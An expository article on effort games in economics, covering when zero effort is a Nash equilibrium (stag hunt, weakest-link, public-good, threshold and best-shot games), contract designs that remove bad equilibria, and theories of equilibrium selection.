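# Races to the bottom in effort games: when withholding effort is an equilibrium

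## Effort games and the race to the bottom: the basic ideas

In an effort game, each member of a group chooses how much effort to give. Effort is burdensome, and the result for everyone depends on how much they all give. Economists and philosophers use these games to study one way groups fail. Each member will work only if the others do, but doubts that they will, so nobody works, even though everyone would be better off if they all did. When effort falls to the minimum for this reason, it is a race to the bottom in one of the phrase's two senses.

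Ananish Chaudhuri, who writes on coordination inside organisations, gives the example of preparing an aircraft between flights. Baggage handlers empty and refill the hold while other groups clean the cabin, load fuel and bring the food, and one slow group is enough to delay the plane. Suppose every group earns a bonus if the plane leaves on time, and that hurrying is tiring. If the fuel team expects the cleaners to be slow, it has no reason to hurry, because the plane will be late anyway. The cleaners expect the same of the fuel team, so they slow down too. Each group's expectation turns out to be correct, and nobody collects the bonus. Every group would gladly hurry if it were sure the others would, and none is exploiting the rest.

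### Best replies and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A player is anyone who makes a choice in the game. A strategy is a player's plan for what to do. If everyone chooses once and at the same time, a strategy is a single action, such as working or resting. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, after subtracting the cost of that player's effort. A best reply is a strategy that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any other, given what the other players choose.

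A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing their choice alone. It is strict if any player who changed alone would do worse or, as Crawford (1991) puts it in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, if each player's strategy is the unique best reply to the others'. An equilibrium can still be bad for every player, because the definition doesn't cover changes that everyone might make together.

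The simplest game in which this matters is the stag hunt, which has two players and two actions. Skyrms (2009) illustrates it in *Evolution and the Social Contract* with two men side by side in a rowing boat, each with one oar. If only one rows, the boat goes in circles. Let each man's payoff be 3 if both row, 0 if he rows alone and 2 if he rests. Each cell below gives the first man's payoff, then the second man's.

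| | Second man rows | Second man rests |
|---|---|---|
| **First man rows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **First man rests** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Joint rowing is a strict equilibrium because a man who stops rowing drops from 3 to 2. Joint resting is also a strict equilibrium, because a man who starts rowing drops from 2 to 0. If only one man rows, each man would gain by switching, the rower from 0 to 2 and the other from 2 to 3, so neither of these outcomes is an equilibrium. If neither man randomises, then, the game has two equilibria, and both men prefer the one in which they row.

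The bad equilibrium is hard to leave because it is strict. If each man thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the other will row, rowing brings him an average of 0.3 and resting brings 2. The good equilibrium also survives a small doubt. A man who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that his partner will rest still averages 2.7 from rowing. Rowing brings an average of 3 times the probability that the partner rows, so it beats resting only when that probability is above two thirds.

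Both men can understand all of this perfectly and still not know what to do, because the rules don't determine what each will expect of the other. Crawford calls this doubt strategic uncertainty. He points out that the usual ways of narrowing down a game's equilibria do little to resolve it, because they mostly check whether a player would stick to an equilibrium that everybody already expects, and both equilibria in the stag hunt pass that check.

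### The prisoner's dilemma

People often describe any group in which nobody works as a prisoner's dilemma, and the confusion matters because the two games call for different remedies. Skyrms gives the prisoner's dilemma these payoffs:

| | Second player gives effort | Second player withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **First player gives effort** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First player withholds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

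If the partner gives effort, a player gets 4 by withholding and 3 by giving effort. If the partner withholds, those payoffs fall to 2 and 1. Withholding is better by 1 either way, so a player doesn't need to guess what the partner will do. Mutual withholding is the only equilibrium, although each player gets 2 instead of the 3 they would get if both gave effort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form, now called the prisoner's dilemma, a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to make the game easier for psychologists to follow.

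The two tables have the same bottom right-hand corner, so an observer who saw only two idle players could not tell which game they were in. The games differ in how a player would act if certain that the partner would work. In the stag hunt he would work too, while in the prisoner's dilemma he would rest and take the 4. A credible assurance is therefore enough to get the rowers in the stag hunt to work, but in the prisoner's dilemma it only makes resting more profitable.

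Changing one payoff can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the rowers' table, a man who rests gets 2 whatever his partner does. In *The Stag Hunt* (2003), Skyrms still calls a game a stag hunt when the player who takes the safe option does slightly better if the other takes the risky one. If a man who rests while his partner rows gets 2.5 instead of 2, joint effort is still an equilibrium, because rowing together gives him 3. If he gets more than 3, joint effort stops being an equilibrium and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

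Shared work does not by itself give people a reason to withhold effort. If two men in a boat sit one behind the other, each with a full set of oars, and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake, each prefers to row whatever the other does. Skyrms calls this Prisoner's Delight.

### Larger groups

Most of the research on effort games concerns groups, and two games account for much of it. In a weakest-link game, which economists also call the minimum-effort game, the smallest effort in the group sets the result for everybody:

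payoff = (smallest effort in the group) − c × (own effort)

The effort cost c, which lies between 0 and 1, is the payoff a player gives up for each unit of their own effort, when each unit of the group minimum is worth 1. Suppose c is 0.5 and three people choose efforts of 7, 7 and 3. The minimum is 3, so the two who gave 7 get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 each, and the one who gave 3 gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. If all three had given 7, each would have got 3.5. Crawford describes the game as a model of a team that shares its output equally, in which the lowest effort is a bottleneck and any effort above it is wasted.

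Suppose everyone chooses the same effort. A player who alone goes higher loses c for each extra unit without raising the minimum. A player who alone goes lower saves c for each unit but loses 1 because the minimum falls too. Either change leaves the player worse off, so every common level of effort, including the lowest, is a strict equilibrium. Cartwright (2018) shows in *The Optimal Strategy in the Minimum Effort Game* that with K possible effort levels there are K equilibria in which nobody randomises, and that every player is better off at each higher level.

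The stag hunt is the smallest case of this game, with two players and effort of 0 or 1. If c is 2/3, each player gets 1/3 for joint effort, −2/3 for effort alone and 0 for no effort. Multiplying these payoffs by 3 and adding 2 gives the rowers' payoffs of 3, 0 and 2 without changing any best reply.

The linear public-good game is the group version of the prisoner's dilemma. For each unit a player contributes, that player gives up 1 and every member of the group, including the giver, gets back m. Here m is below 1, but m times the size of the group is above 1. Suppose four people have 10 units each and m is 0.4. If everyone gives everything, the pot holds 40 units and each person gets back 16, which is 6 more than if nobody had given. A person who keeps the 10 units while the other three give theirs still gets back 12, and ends up with 22. Whatever the others do, a player loses a net 0.6 on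 each unit given, so a player who cares only about this payoff gives nothing. Giving nothing while benefiting from what others give is called free riding.

Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, use two terms that describe the difference. A game has spillovers if one player's choice affects the payoffs of others. It has strategic complementarity if a higher choice by one player raises the best choice of another. The linear public-good game has only spillovers, because my neighbour's gift makes me richer but leaves my best reply at zero. The weakest-link game has both, since a higher minimum among the others gives me a reason to work harder. Cooper and John show that the symmetric games they study, in which payoffs change smoothly with effort, can have several symmetric equilibria only if they have strategic complementarity. They reserve the term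 coordination failure for a group that stays in one equilibrium, although another would be better for all, because nobody gains by moving alone.

### What "only if the others do" can mean

A ground crew member who says "I won't hurry unless the rest do" could mean any of three things.

A speaker who says he will hold back if others do may be choosing his best reply to what he expects of them, as in the stag hunt and the weakest-link game. He need not care about fairness or the other crews, only see that his effort is wasted if they hold back. His choice changes when his expectations change. For example, the rower starts to row once he thinks the chance that his partner will row is above two thirds.

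Some players may prefer to match what others do. In a linear public-good game, a player who cares only about his own payoff has no reason to give more when others give more, so anyone who does must care about something else, such as fairness or the shame of letting others do the work. Economists call this behavior conditional cooperation, and many participants in experiments show it. It can change the game people are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that resting while the partner works feels bad enough to lower a player's payoff by 1.5. The temptation payoff then falls from 4 to 2.5, which is less than the 3 from joint effort. The money payoffs are still those of a prisoner's dilemma, but once the players' feelings are counted, the game is a stag hunt, in which each has to guess whether the other will work. A race to the bottom can therefore also occur in a public-good game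 if the players are conditional cooperators.

A statement such as "I'll work if you do" may instead express a binding rule. The speaker commits in advance to an action for each thing the others might do, and a device such as a contract or a computer program carries out the rule whether or not he later regrets it. Game theorists call such a rule a reaction function. Players can use one in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, provided the game lets them bind themselves. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a player gains nothing by resting if his partner is bound to work exactly when he does, because the partner then rests too.

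### The phrase and its ancestry

The use of "race to the bottom" for effort comes from Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), who study binding commitments of this kind. They use it in passing, and in quotation marks, for players who will not exert effort unless others do, and say only that the low-effort outcome "may be" a Nash equilibrium. They are right to be cautious, since whether it is an equilibrium depends on the payoffs.

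The phrase "race to the bottom" more often refers to governments undercutting one another's taxes or standards. A government can gain by doing this even if the others don't, because it attracts business from them. In a stag hunt or weakest-link game, by contrast, a player who withholds effort while the others work ends up worse off than if he had joined them.

The idea is much older than the phrase. Rousseau (1755), in the *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality*, imagined early humans hunting a deer together. Each saw that success required him to stay at his post, but if a hare came within reach he "pursued it without scruple" and cared little that his companions lost their prey. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, calls this "a story that became a game", and notes that Rousseau left open what a hare and a share of the deer are worth. If the hare is worth more than the share, the hunter leaves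 even when he is sure his companions will stay, and the story is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Rousseau explained the hunter's behavior by saying that these people hardly thought about the next day, whereas the hunter of modern game theory thinks ahead and goes after hares because he is afraid the others will.

Two papers brought the weakest-link version into economics in 1983. One of them, Bryant's *A Simple Rational Expectations Keynes-type Model*, applied it to a whole economy. In Cooper and John's account of the model, output per head equals the smallest input that anyone supplies. Everyone supplying the same input is an equilibrium at any level from zero up to the efficient one, so the economy can get stuck at a low level. The model could therefore describe a slump without assuming that people misjudge the future or that wages fail to fall.

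Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, came to the same rule from the theory of public goods. Economists had generally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer also considered the weakest-link rule, under which only the smallest contribution counts, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain, and the best-shot rule, under which only the largest counts. He concluded that, compared with the summation rule, people fall short of the ideal amount by less under the weakest-link rule and by more under best-shot. He thought this could explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour, since everyone's survival may then depend on each person doing their duty.

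The argument holds for free riding, because a person who lets a link break loses the chain along with everybody else, but it is less reassuring about strategic uncertainty. Cartwright reports that play in weakest-link experiments often converges on the equilibrium in which everyone chooses low effort, although there are exceptions.

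## Theory: when no effort from anyone is a Nash equilibrium

Whether a group can settle on nobody working depends on what one person could achieve alone. Suppose everyone else gives nothing. If some amount of effort would leave the remaining person better off than joining in the idleness, then idleness is not an equilibrium. If no amount would, and the same is true of every member, then it is. Write u(e, 0) for a player's payoff from giving effort e while all the others give zero. The low-effort equilibrium, in which every player gives the least effort allowed, exists exactly when each player has

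u(e, 0) ≤ u(0, 0) for every effort e,

and it is strict when lone effort always leaves the player worse off.

The test doesn't depend on how much the group would gain by working together. If the airline doubles the ground crew's bonus for leaving on time, a fuel team that expects slow cleaners still has no reason to hurry, because hurrying alone doesn't get the plane away. Showing that idleness is the group's only equilibrium requires checking the other outcomes too.

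### Four kinds of group work

Economists use the word "technology" for the rule that turns individual efforts into a result. The weakest-link and linear public-good games have two such rules, and threshold and best-shot games have two other common ones. Suppose each member either works or does nothing, working lowers a member's payoff by 1, and success raises every member's payoff by v, including those who did nothing. In a threshold game, the group succeeds if at least k members work. In a best-shot game, one worker is enough. The table leaves out equilibria in which players randomise.

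| Technology | Gain from lone effort | Is "nobody works" an equilibrium? | Is it the only one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | −c per unit | Yes, and strict | No: every common level of effort is one |
| Linear public good | m − 1 per unit, which is negative | Yes, and strict | Yes |
| Threshold, k of 2 or more | −1 | Yes, and strict | Not if v is at least 1: any k people working, with the rest idle, is another |
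| Best shot | v − 1 | Only if v is at most 1 | Yes if v is below 1 |

In a threshold game, people may withhold effort to free ride or because they doubt that enough others will contribute. Say a van is stuck, three of five passengers must push to free it, and getting away is worth 3 to each of them. If nobody pushes, everyone gets 0, and a lone pusher would get −1, so nobody pushing is an equilibrium. Exactly three pushing is also an equilibrium, because each pusher gets 2 and would get 0 by stopping, while each onlooker gets 3 and would get 2 by joining in. With any other number of pushers, at least one of them would do better to stop. A passenger who hears that two others are pushing will therefore join them, but one who hears that three are pushing will not. When the threshold is the whole group, nobody can free ride, and the game is a weakest-link game with two levels of effort.

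In a best-shot game one person's effort is enough, so nobody risks wasting effort because others withhold theirs. Suppose a water main bursts and one phone call will get it repaired. The call costs the caller 1, and the repair is worth 0.6 to each of five neighbours, or 3 in total. Nobody calls, because the caller would lose 0.4. This is free riding, as in the linear public-good game. If the repair is worth 2 to each neighbour, nobody calling is no longer an equilibrium, because anyone who expected the others not to call would do so. There are then five equilibria with one caller each, and the rules of the game don't determine which neighbour calls.

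The street can still end up with no call, so the absence of a call does not prove that everyone staying silent was an equilibrium. Suppose each neighbour stays silent with the same probability. Calling brings 1 for certain, while staying silent brings 2 if somebody else calls and 0 otherwise, so each is willing to randomise only if the chance that all the others stay silent is one half. With two neighbours, each stays silent half the time and nobody calls in a quarter of cases. With ten, each stays silent about 93% of the time and nobody calls in 46% of cases.

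*Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision* (Hovi, 1986) classifies such problems by the properties of the good and of the group that would benefit, and argues that many of them are not prisoner's dilemmas. The other games include the Volunteer's Dilemma, as in the burst water main example, and a variant of the stag hunt (also called the Assurance Game).

In both weakest-link and public-good games, the lowest effort is "safe", meaning that it has the best guaranteed payoff (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025, *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*). In the public-good game, but not the weakest-link game, it is also the best choice whatever the others do.

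### Every common level of effort in the weakest-link game

As the first section showed, every common level of effort in a weakest-link game, including the lowest, is a strict equilibrium when c is between 0 and 1. A player who alone raises their effort wastes the extra effort, and one who alone lowers it loses more than the saved effort is worth.

If players choose different efforts, at least one of them is above the minimum. That player can reduce their effort to the minimum without changing the minimum, and saves c per unit by doing so. The only pure-strategy equilibria are therefore those in which everyone chooses the same effort.

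The argument holds for any number of players from two upwards, because any one player can lower the minimum but cannot raise it alone. The cost c matters only in that it must lie between 0 and 1, so a pair with c at 0.1 and a team of two hundred with c at 0.9 have the same equilibria. Yet people's behaviour varies with the cost. In the experiments of Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil that Crawford analysed, large groups fell towards the lowest effort while c was 0.5 and moved to the highest when it was 0. The list of equilibria cannot explain that difference, and the next section covers theories that try to.

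At c = 0, as Crawford notes, any outcome in which at least two players choose the minimum is an equilibrium, since no player can raise the minimum alone. No effort from anyone is therefore still an equilibrium, but a weak one, because a player who works harder loses nothing. Above c = 1, a unit of effort costs more than it returns even if everybody matches it, so no effort is the only equilibrium.

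Group size and cost do enter once players randomise. Cartwright starts from a single step up, from effort k − 1 to effort k. The step costs c for certain and brings 1 only if everybody else reaches k, so it pays when the probability of that is at least c. In every equilibrium with randomising, all players mix between the same two levels, and each chooses the higher one with probability

p = c^(1/(n − 1)),

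where n is the number of players. At c = 0.5 this is 0.5 for a pair and about 0.84 for a group of five. With seven effort levels there are 21 of these equilibria on top of the seven common levels. Their behaviour is odd, as Cartwright remarks, because a higher cost goes with a higher probability of working hard. The formula finds the probability that keeps everyone indifferent between the two levels, and when effort costs more, others must be more reliable to keep a player indifferent. The expected payoff is the same as if everyone gave the lower of the two efforts, so the occasional hard work does the players no good on average.

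### A flooded island, and a way out of the game

Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link rule with Anarchia, a low-lying island where each resident builds a stretch of dyke along their part of the coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch. If the neighbours build nothing, a resident's own dyke is useless, so it is an equilibrium for nobody to build.

Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, points out that the weakest-link argument leaves out an owner's option to wall off their own land. Suppose a square island has one owner in the western half and another in the eastern half, each with a coastline as long as two sides of the square. The western owner can add a wall down the middle and enclose the western half entirely. That takes three sides of dyke instead of two, but it keeps the land dry whatever the neighbour does. Nobody building then remains an equilibrium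 only if neither owner values dry land at more than the cost of three sides. The inner wall is also wasteful. The eastern owner can use it and needs only two more sides, so together they build five sides where four would have protected everyone.

The objection applies only to the example. The weakest-link rule still fits a chain or an aircraft on the ground, where no team can complete its own share of a departure. But the test should include any private fallback a member has. Brooks's diagram also covers owners who value protection differently. If the eastern owner thinks even two sides are too expensive, and there is no inner wall, the western owner gives up as well. One member for whom the work is never worthwhile is then enough to make no effort from anyone the only equilibrium.

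### Why some games have several equilibria

Cooper and John show that a game can have several symmetric equilibria only if it has strategic complementarity, and that those equilibria can be ranked by welfare when there are spillovers.

Let b(e) be a player's best reply when all the others give effort e. A symmetric equilibrium is an effort level at which b(e) = e. If b never rises as the others work harder, then b(e) − e falls as e rises and can equal zero only once. So a game with two symmetric equilibria must have a range of effort over which a player wants to work harder because the others do, which is called strategic complementarity. Somewhere between the two equilibria, b must rise at least one for one with e, because both rise by the same amount from one equilibrium to the next.

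In a made-up game, a player who exerts effort x while the others all exert e, between 0 and 1, earns x(3e² − 2e³) − x²/2. The best reply is b(e) = 3e² − 2e³, which equals e at 0, 0.5 and 1. Each player earns 0, 0.125 and 0.5 in these three equilibria, respectively. The middle one is unstable because, near 0.5, the best reply changes by about 1.5 times any change in the others' effort. If everyone slips to 0.4, successive best replies are about 0.35, 0.28 and 0.20. Players who kept replying this way would approach zero effort, even though each would earn more in either of the other equilibria.

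The equilibria are ranked because of spillovers. When others work harder, a player's payoff rises even if she changes nothing, and switching to her new best reply cannot lower it. Each player therefore prefers the equilibrium in which the others do more, so a higher equilibrium is better for everyone. In smooth games with spillovers, even the best equilibrium falls short of what the group could achieve, because players ignore the benefit that a little more effort would bring to others. In the weakest-link game, however, the highest common effort level is both an equilibrium and the best outcome the group can reach, which is why the low equilibria look so senseless.

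In their general model, Cooper and John assume that when everyone gives next to nothing, a player gains by giving slightly more, so a trap has low but positive effort. Bryant's economy, described in the first section, does have an equilibrium with no effort. Its equilibria range from zero up to a ceiling, where the last unit of consumption is worth just the effort it takes. If effort x has a disutility of x²/2 and each unit of consumption is worth 1, the ceiling is 1. Each person's payoff is 0 when everyone's effort is 0, 0.375 when it is 0.5, and 0.5 when it is 1. Above 1, anyone would cut back even though output would fall, because the saved effort would be worth more than the lost consumption.

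Complementarity can do damage even where there is only one equilibrium, because it magnifies shocks, as Cooper and John show. Suppose each person's best reply falls by half a unit when everyone else cuts effort by one unit, and a shock would make each person cut effort by one unit if the others kept theirs unchanged. Since the others also cut, each person cuts further in response, and effort settles two units lower.

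### What repetition does

People who work together usually do so more than once, so they can threaten to stop cooperating. In the linear public-good game, this threat makes full contribution possible. Suppose that after each round the group plays another with probability δ. Each player contributes everything until someone holds back, and nothing from then on.

Take the earlier example, with four players, 10 units each and m at 0.4. A player earns 16 a round while all four give. A player who holds back earns 22 in that round and 10 in every later one, which is a gain of 6 now and a loss of 6 per round afterwards. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.5 that is exactly one, so the gain and the loss balance, and above 0.5 holding back loses money. In general a player who holds back saves 1 − m on each unit in the current round and loses nm − 1 on each unit in every later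 round. Full contribution is therefore an equilibrium when

(1 − m) ≤ (nm − 1) × δ/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (1 − m)/((n − 1)m).

If m stays at 0.4, a group of ten needs a δ of about 0.17, because each round of cooperation is worth much more. If the total return on a unit stays at 1.6 instead, m falls to 0.16 and the same group needs a δ of 0.58.

The threat is credible because once everyone has stopped giving, each player does best by giving nothing. For the same reason, never giving at all is still an equilibrium, so repetition adds good equilibria without removing the bad one. If the other three never give, a player who gives loses 0.6 per unit in that round and doesn't change what the others do later.

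It does change the nature of the problem. Suppose δ is 0.75, so the group expects four rounds in all. The table compares two plans for one player when each of the other three either follows the threat strategy or never gives.

| | All three others follow the threat strategy | Two do, one never gives | None does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Follow the threat strategy** | 64 | 42 | 34 |
| **Never give** | 52 | 48 | 40 |

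The threat strategy is the better plan only if all three others follow it. If even one doesn't, cooperation collapses after the first round, and the player has given 10 units for too small a return. Free riding is no longer always best, but the player must now be sure of everyone else, much as in a weakest-link game. A credible assurance could therefore help, but the group can still fail to cooperate if its members doubt one another.

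Repetition can sustain contributions in a linear public-good game only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they do know, nobody gives in the final round, so no threat is left to support giving in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The only equilibrium outcome is then zero contribution in every round.

Games that already have a good equilibrium in each round do not unravel like this. In the game of *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026), team members play for three rounds. In each round they choose between a team task and an individual one, and can pay 15 to raise the team's skill by b for the remaining rounds, where b is an even number between 2 and 20. In one equilibrium the players always choose the team task, and when b is 16 or more they invest in all three rounds, which is efficient. In another they always choose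 the individual task and never invest, because team skill is worth nothing to a player who expects to work alone. Both equilibria are subgame perfect, meaning the planned choices remain best replies at every later stage.

### Sharing output and paying for targets

An employer or a partnership can also change the payoffs. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, asked whether a team could cure free riding through the way it divides its output. He found that when output varies smoothly with effort, no rule that hands out exactly the whole output makes efficient effort an equilibrium. Each member works efficiently only if they gain the full value of any extra unit they produce, and the members cannot all receive the whole of the same unit.

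Suppose four workers split their output equally. Output is the sum of their efforts, and effort e costs a worker e²/2. The efficient effort is 1 each, which gives everyone a payoff of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. But each worker keeps only a quarter of each extra unit they produce, so each chooses an effort of 0.25 and gets about 0.22. Nobody withholds effort completely, because the first bit of effort costs almost nothing and still earns the worker a quarter of what it produces.

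Holmström's solution was an outsider who can keep the output if the team falls short. Suppose the outsider pays each worker 1 if total output reaches 4, and nothing otherwise. This turns the free-riding problem into a threshold game. Everyone giving 1 is an equilibrium, since a worker who slacks loses 1 and saves at most 0.5. But nobody working is also an equilibrium, because if the other three do nothing, a lone worker would have to give 4 units, at a cost of 8, to earn 1. Each worker then gets 0, which is worse than the 0.22 they had under equal sharing.

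### Making effort the only equilibrium

Winter (2003), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, asked what it would cost to eliminate the bad equilibrium as well. In the model, the employer sees only whether a project succeeds and pays each worker a bonus if it does. Winter (2024), in lectures with the same title, uses a project that succeeds only if every task succeeds. A task always succeeds if its worker makes the effort, and half the time otherwise.

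With two workers, Ana and Ben, the project succeeds with probability 0.25 if neither works, 0.5 if one does and 1 if both do. Effort costs 1. If Ben works, Ana's effort raises the probability of success by 0.5, so a bonus of 2 for success just covers her cost. A bonus slightly above 2 for each makes joint work an equilibrium. But if Ben shirks, Ana's effort adds only 0.25. With bonuses of 2, she gets 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 by shirking too and 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0 by working alone. Joint shirking is therefore also a strict equilibrium, and the game is a stag hunt.

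To rule out joint shirking, the employer must make it worthwhile for at least one of them to work alone, which takes a bonus of 4. If Ana gets slightly more than 4, she works whatever Ben does. Ben knows this, so slightly more than 2 is enough for him. The total is just over 6, compared with 4 for the contract that leaves joint shirking possible. Splitting 6 equally would fail, because a worker whose partner shirks would get 0.5 from working and 0.75 from shirking. Equal pay that guarantees effort costs 8.

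Two identical people then do identical work for different pay, which Winter calls discrimination. Winter proved that the cheapest bonuses that guarantee effort are different for every worker exactly when the technology has increasing returns, meaning that each additional worker adds more to the probability of success than the one before. If the last worker to join adds no more than any earlier one, equal bonuses are cheapest. Very small differences between workers can determine who gets which bonus. In one of Winter's examples, three workers have effort costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, and their bonuses are 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004.

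The cost of guaranteeing that everyone works rises quickly with the number of workers. For three equal workers, the bonuses of 8, 4 and 2 add up to 14, while a contract that only makes joint work possible costs 6. If the same pattern continues to ten workers, the totals are 2,046 and 20. If the project can succeed only when everybody works, as under a pure weakest-link rule, no bonus for success can guarantee effort, because a person working alone doesn't raise the probability of success.

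An employer who can see effort and pay for it directly can guarantee it even then, but at extra cost. In an example from Halac's *Contracting for Coordination* (2024), taking part costs each of two people 1 if the other does too and 2 if not. Paying each of them 1 leaves both "everyone takes part" and "nobody does" as equilibria, while paying one of them 2 and the other 1 leaves only the first. The general method is to put people in order and pay each just enough to join if everyone ahead joins and everyone behind stays out. Halac adds that when one person's participation makes another's less worthwhile, the guarantee costs nothing extra, because the cheapest contract already has only one equilibrium. This fits Cooper and John's result that there is no second equilibrium without complementarity.

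The same logic applies to raising money. In another of Halac's examples, a firm needs 3 units of capital from two investors, one with 1 unit and one with 2. Each unit invested adds a third to the chance of success, and both investors could earn a safe 10% elsewhere. The cheapest way to guarantee that both invest is to promise the large investor 15% if the project succeeds, which is worth taking even if the small investor stays out, and to promise the small one 10%. This costs 0.4 units in total. Reassuring the small investor first would take a promise of 30% and cost 0.5 in total. The larger investor gets the better rate because its capital adds more to the chance of success.

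### Cheaper guarantees

Much of the later work looks for ways to pay workers less in total or less unequally. Winter points out that having the workers move in turn is cheaper. Suppose Ben can see whether Ana has worked. With a bonus just above 2, he will work if she has and shirk if she hasn't. Ana's effort therefore raises the probability of success from 0.25 to 1, so a bonus of 1.33 is enough for her. The total of 3.33 is well below the 6 needed to guarantee effort when they choose at the same time, and also below the 4 of the contract that leaves joint shirking possible.

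Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2021) keep the choices simultaneous but make the offers private. Yuan (2026) explains in *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting* that this removes the discrimination and costs less than Winter's scheme, but workers cannot see what their colleagues have been offered. In the versions where one worker's bonus depends on another's offer, workers may be unable to check their own terms until the job is over.

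Yuan proposes a contract with equal pay and public terms. Suppose effort costs each of two workers, Ana and Ben, 200, and the project succeeds with probability 1 if neither shirks, 1/3 if one does and 1/9 if both do. Ana first chooses publicly between "collaborate" and "monopolize". If she collaborates, she and Ben each get 303 on success. If she monopolizes, she gets 906 on success and Ben gets nothing. Monopolizing and working alone would bring her an expected 906/3 − 200 = 102, while collaborating and then shirking would bring only 303/3 = 101, even if Ben works. So when Ben sees her collaborate, he can conclude that she means to work, and he works too. Ana then gets 303 − 200 = 103, more than she would get by monopolizing. The two bonuses total 606, compared with 1,200 under Winter's scheme, which would pay 900 and 300.

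The scheme relies on Ben drawing the right conclusion from a choice that Ana turned down, and with these numbers he must notice a difference of only one unit in a hundred. It also doesn't eliminate every bad Nash equilibrium. Yuan acknowledges one in which Ana monopolizes because she plans to shirk if she ever collaborates. To exclude it, Yuan assumes that players discard, step by step, any strategy that never does better than some other and sometimes does worse. This is reasonable for careful players, but it is a stronger assumption than Nash equilibrium requires.

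An employer who can reorganise the work may not need any of this. In Hatakeyama's *Incentives and discrimination* (2025), two consultants must produce an analysis and a report. If one does all the analysis and the other writes the whole report, the project fails unless both work. If each does half of each task, each person's effort raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, whether or not the other works. With an effort cost of 1, equal bonuses just above 2 then make working the best choice whatever the colleague does. Hatakeyama proves that a firm free to choose among a wide range of technologies would always pick one like this and pay everyone the same. Many firms have less freedom. Airlines, for example, cannot make fuelling and cleaning an aircraft independent by having each worker do half of both jobs.

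In *Monitoring Teams*, Winter, Halac and Kremer (2024) let the employer choose how to group workers for measuring their performance. They found that an employer who needs work to be the only equilibrium always uses all the available monitoring capacity, while one who accepts work as one of several equilibria may not. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) also finds a gap between these two aims, since the cheapest contract that makes everyone working an equilibrium leaves everyone shirking as an equilibrium too.

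Some contracts have the opposite problem, and nobody working is the only equilibrium. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) considers workers who know the average output their efforts will produce but not the odds around that average, and who judge their pay by the worst case. Each worker is essential, so output is zero if any one of them gives no effort. The paper calls a set of efforts robust if it is a Nash equilibrium whatever the odds turn out to be. Unless every worker's pay is a fixed sum plus a fixed share of output, the only robust equilibrium is that nobody works. A bonus for hitting a target fails because its value depends on the odds of landing just above or just below the target, and that uncertainty disappears only at zero effort. Winter's bonuses avoid this problem because average output determines the odds when a project can only succeed or fail. Proportional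 pay keeps joint effort possible, but it does not remove the low-effort equilibrium when every worker is essential, because someone who works while the others do not produces nothing and gets no share of output to make up for the effort.

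## Theory: which equilibrium players are likely to reach

A weakest-link game has one equilibrium for each common level of effort, and every player prefers the highest, so it is not obvious why a group would end up at the lowest. Economists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. Some ask what perfectly rational players would conclude, and others model how ordinary players adjust, make errors and learn. Most of their theories imply that effort falls as its cost rises, as the group grows, or both. Their predictions differ most for small groups in which effort costs little.

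### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player a higher payoff. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either action.

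The two criteria can conflict in the weakest-link game with two players and efforts of 1 or 2. A player's own payoffs are:

| | Partner gives 1 | Partner gives 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player gives 1** | 1 − c | 1 − c |
| **Player gives 2** | 1 − 2c | 2 − 2c |

Joint high effort gives each player 2 − 2c, twice the payoff from joint low effort, so it is payoff-dominant whenever c is below 1. Against a partner who is equally likely to choose effort 1 or 2, high effort yields an average of 1.5 − 2c and low effort yields 1 − c. High effort is therefore better only if c is below 1/2, and above that low effort is risk-dominant. At c = 0.6, each player would get 0.8 from joint high effort and 0.4 from joint low effort, but low effort is still risk-dominant.

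Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, get the same answer by comparing what a player loses by deviating alone. A player who alone moves up from 1 to 2 loses c, and one who alone moves down from 2 to 1 loses 1 − c. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger loss from deviating alone.

We can also express this with the basin of attraction of high effort, which is the highest probability of the partner withholding effort at which giving effort is still a best reply. In this game the basin is 1 − c. The rowers in the first section have c = 2/3, so their basin is 1/3. Because this is below one half, resting is risk-dominant.

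Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority, so their theory selects the highest effort in a weakest-link game of any size. But a player who chooses the highest effort must trust everyone else to do the same. Suppose c is 0.5 and a player is 95% sure that each colleague will work hard. Working hard is then the better choice if there is only one colleague. With fourteen colleagues who choose independently, the chance that all of them work hard is about 49%, so holding back is better.

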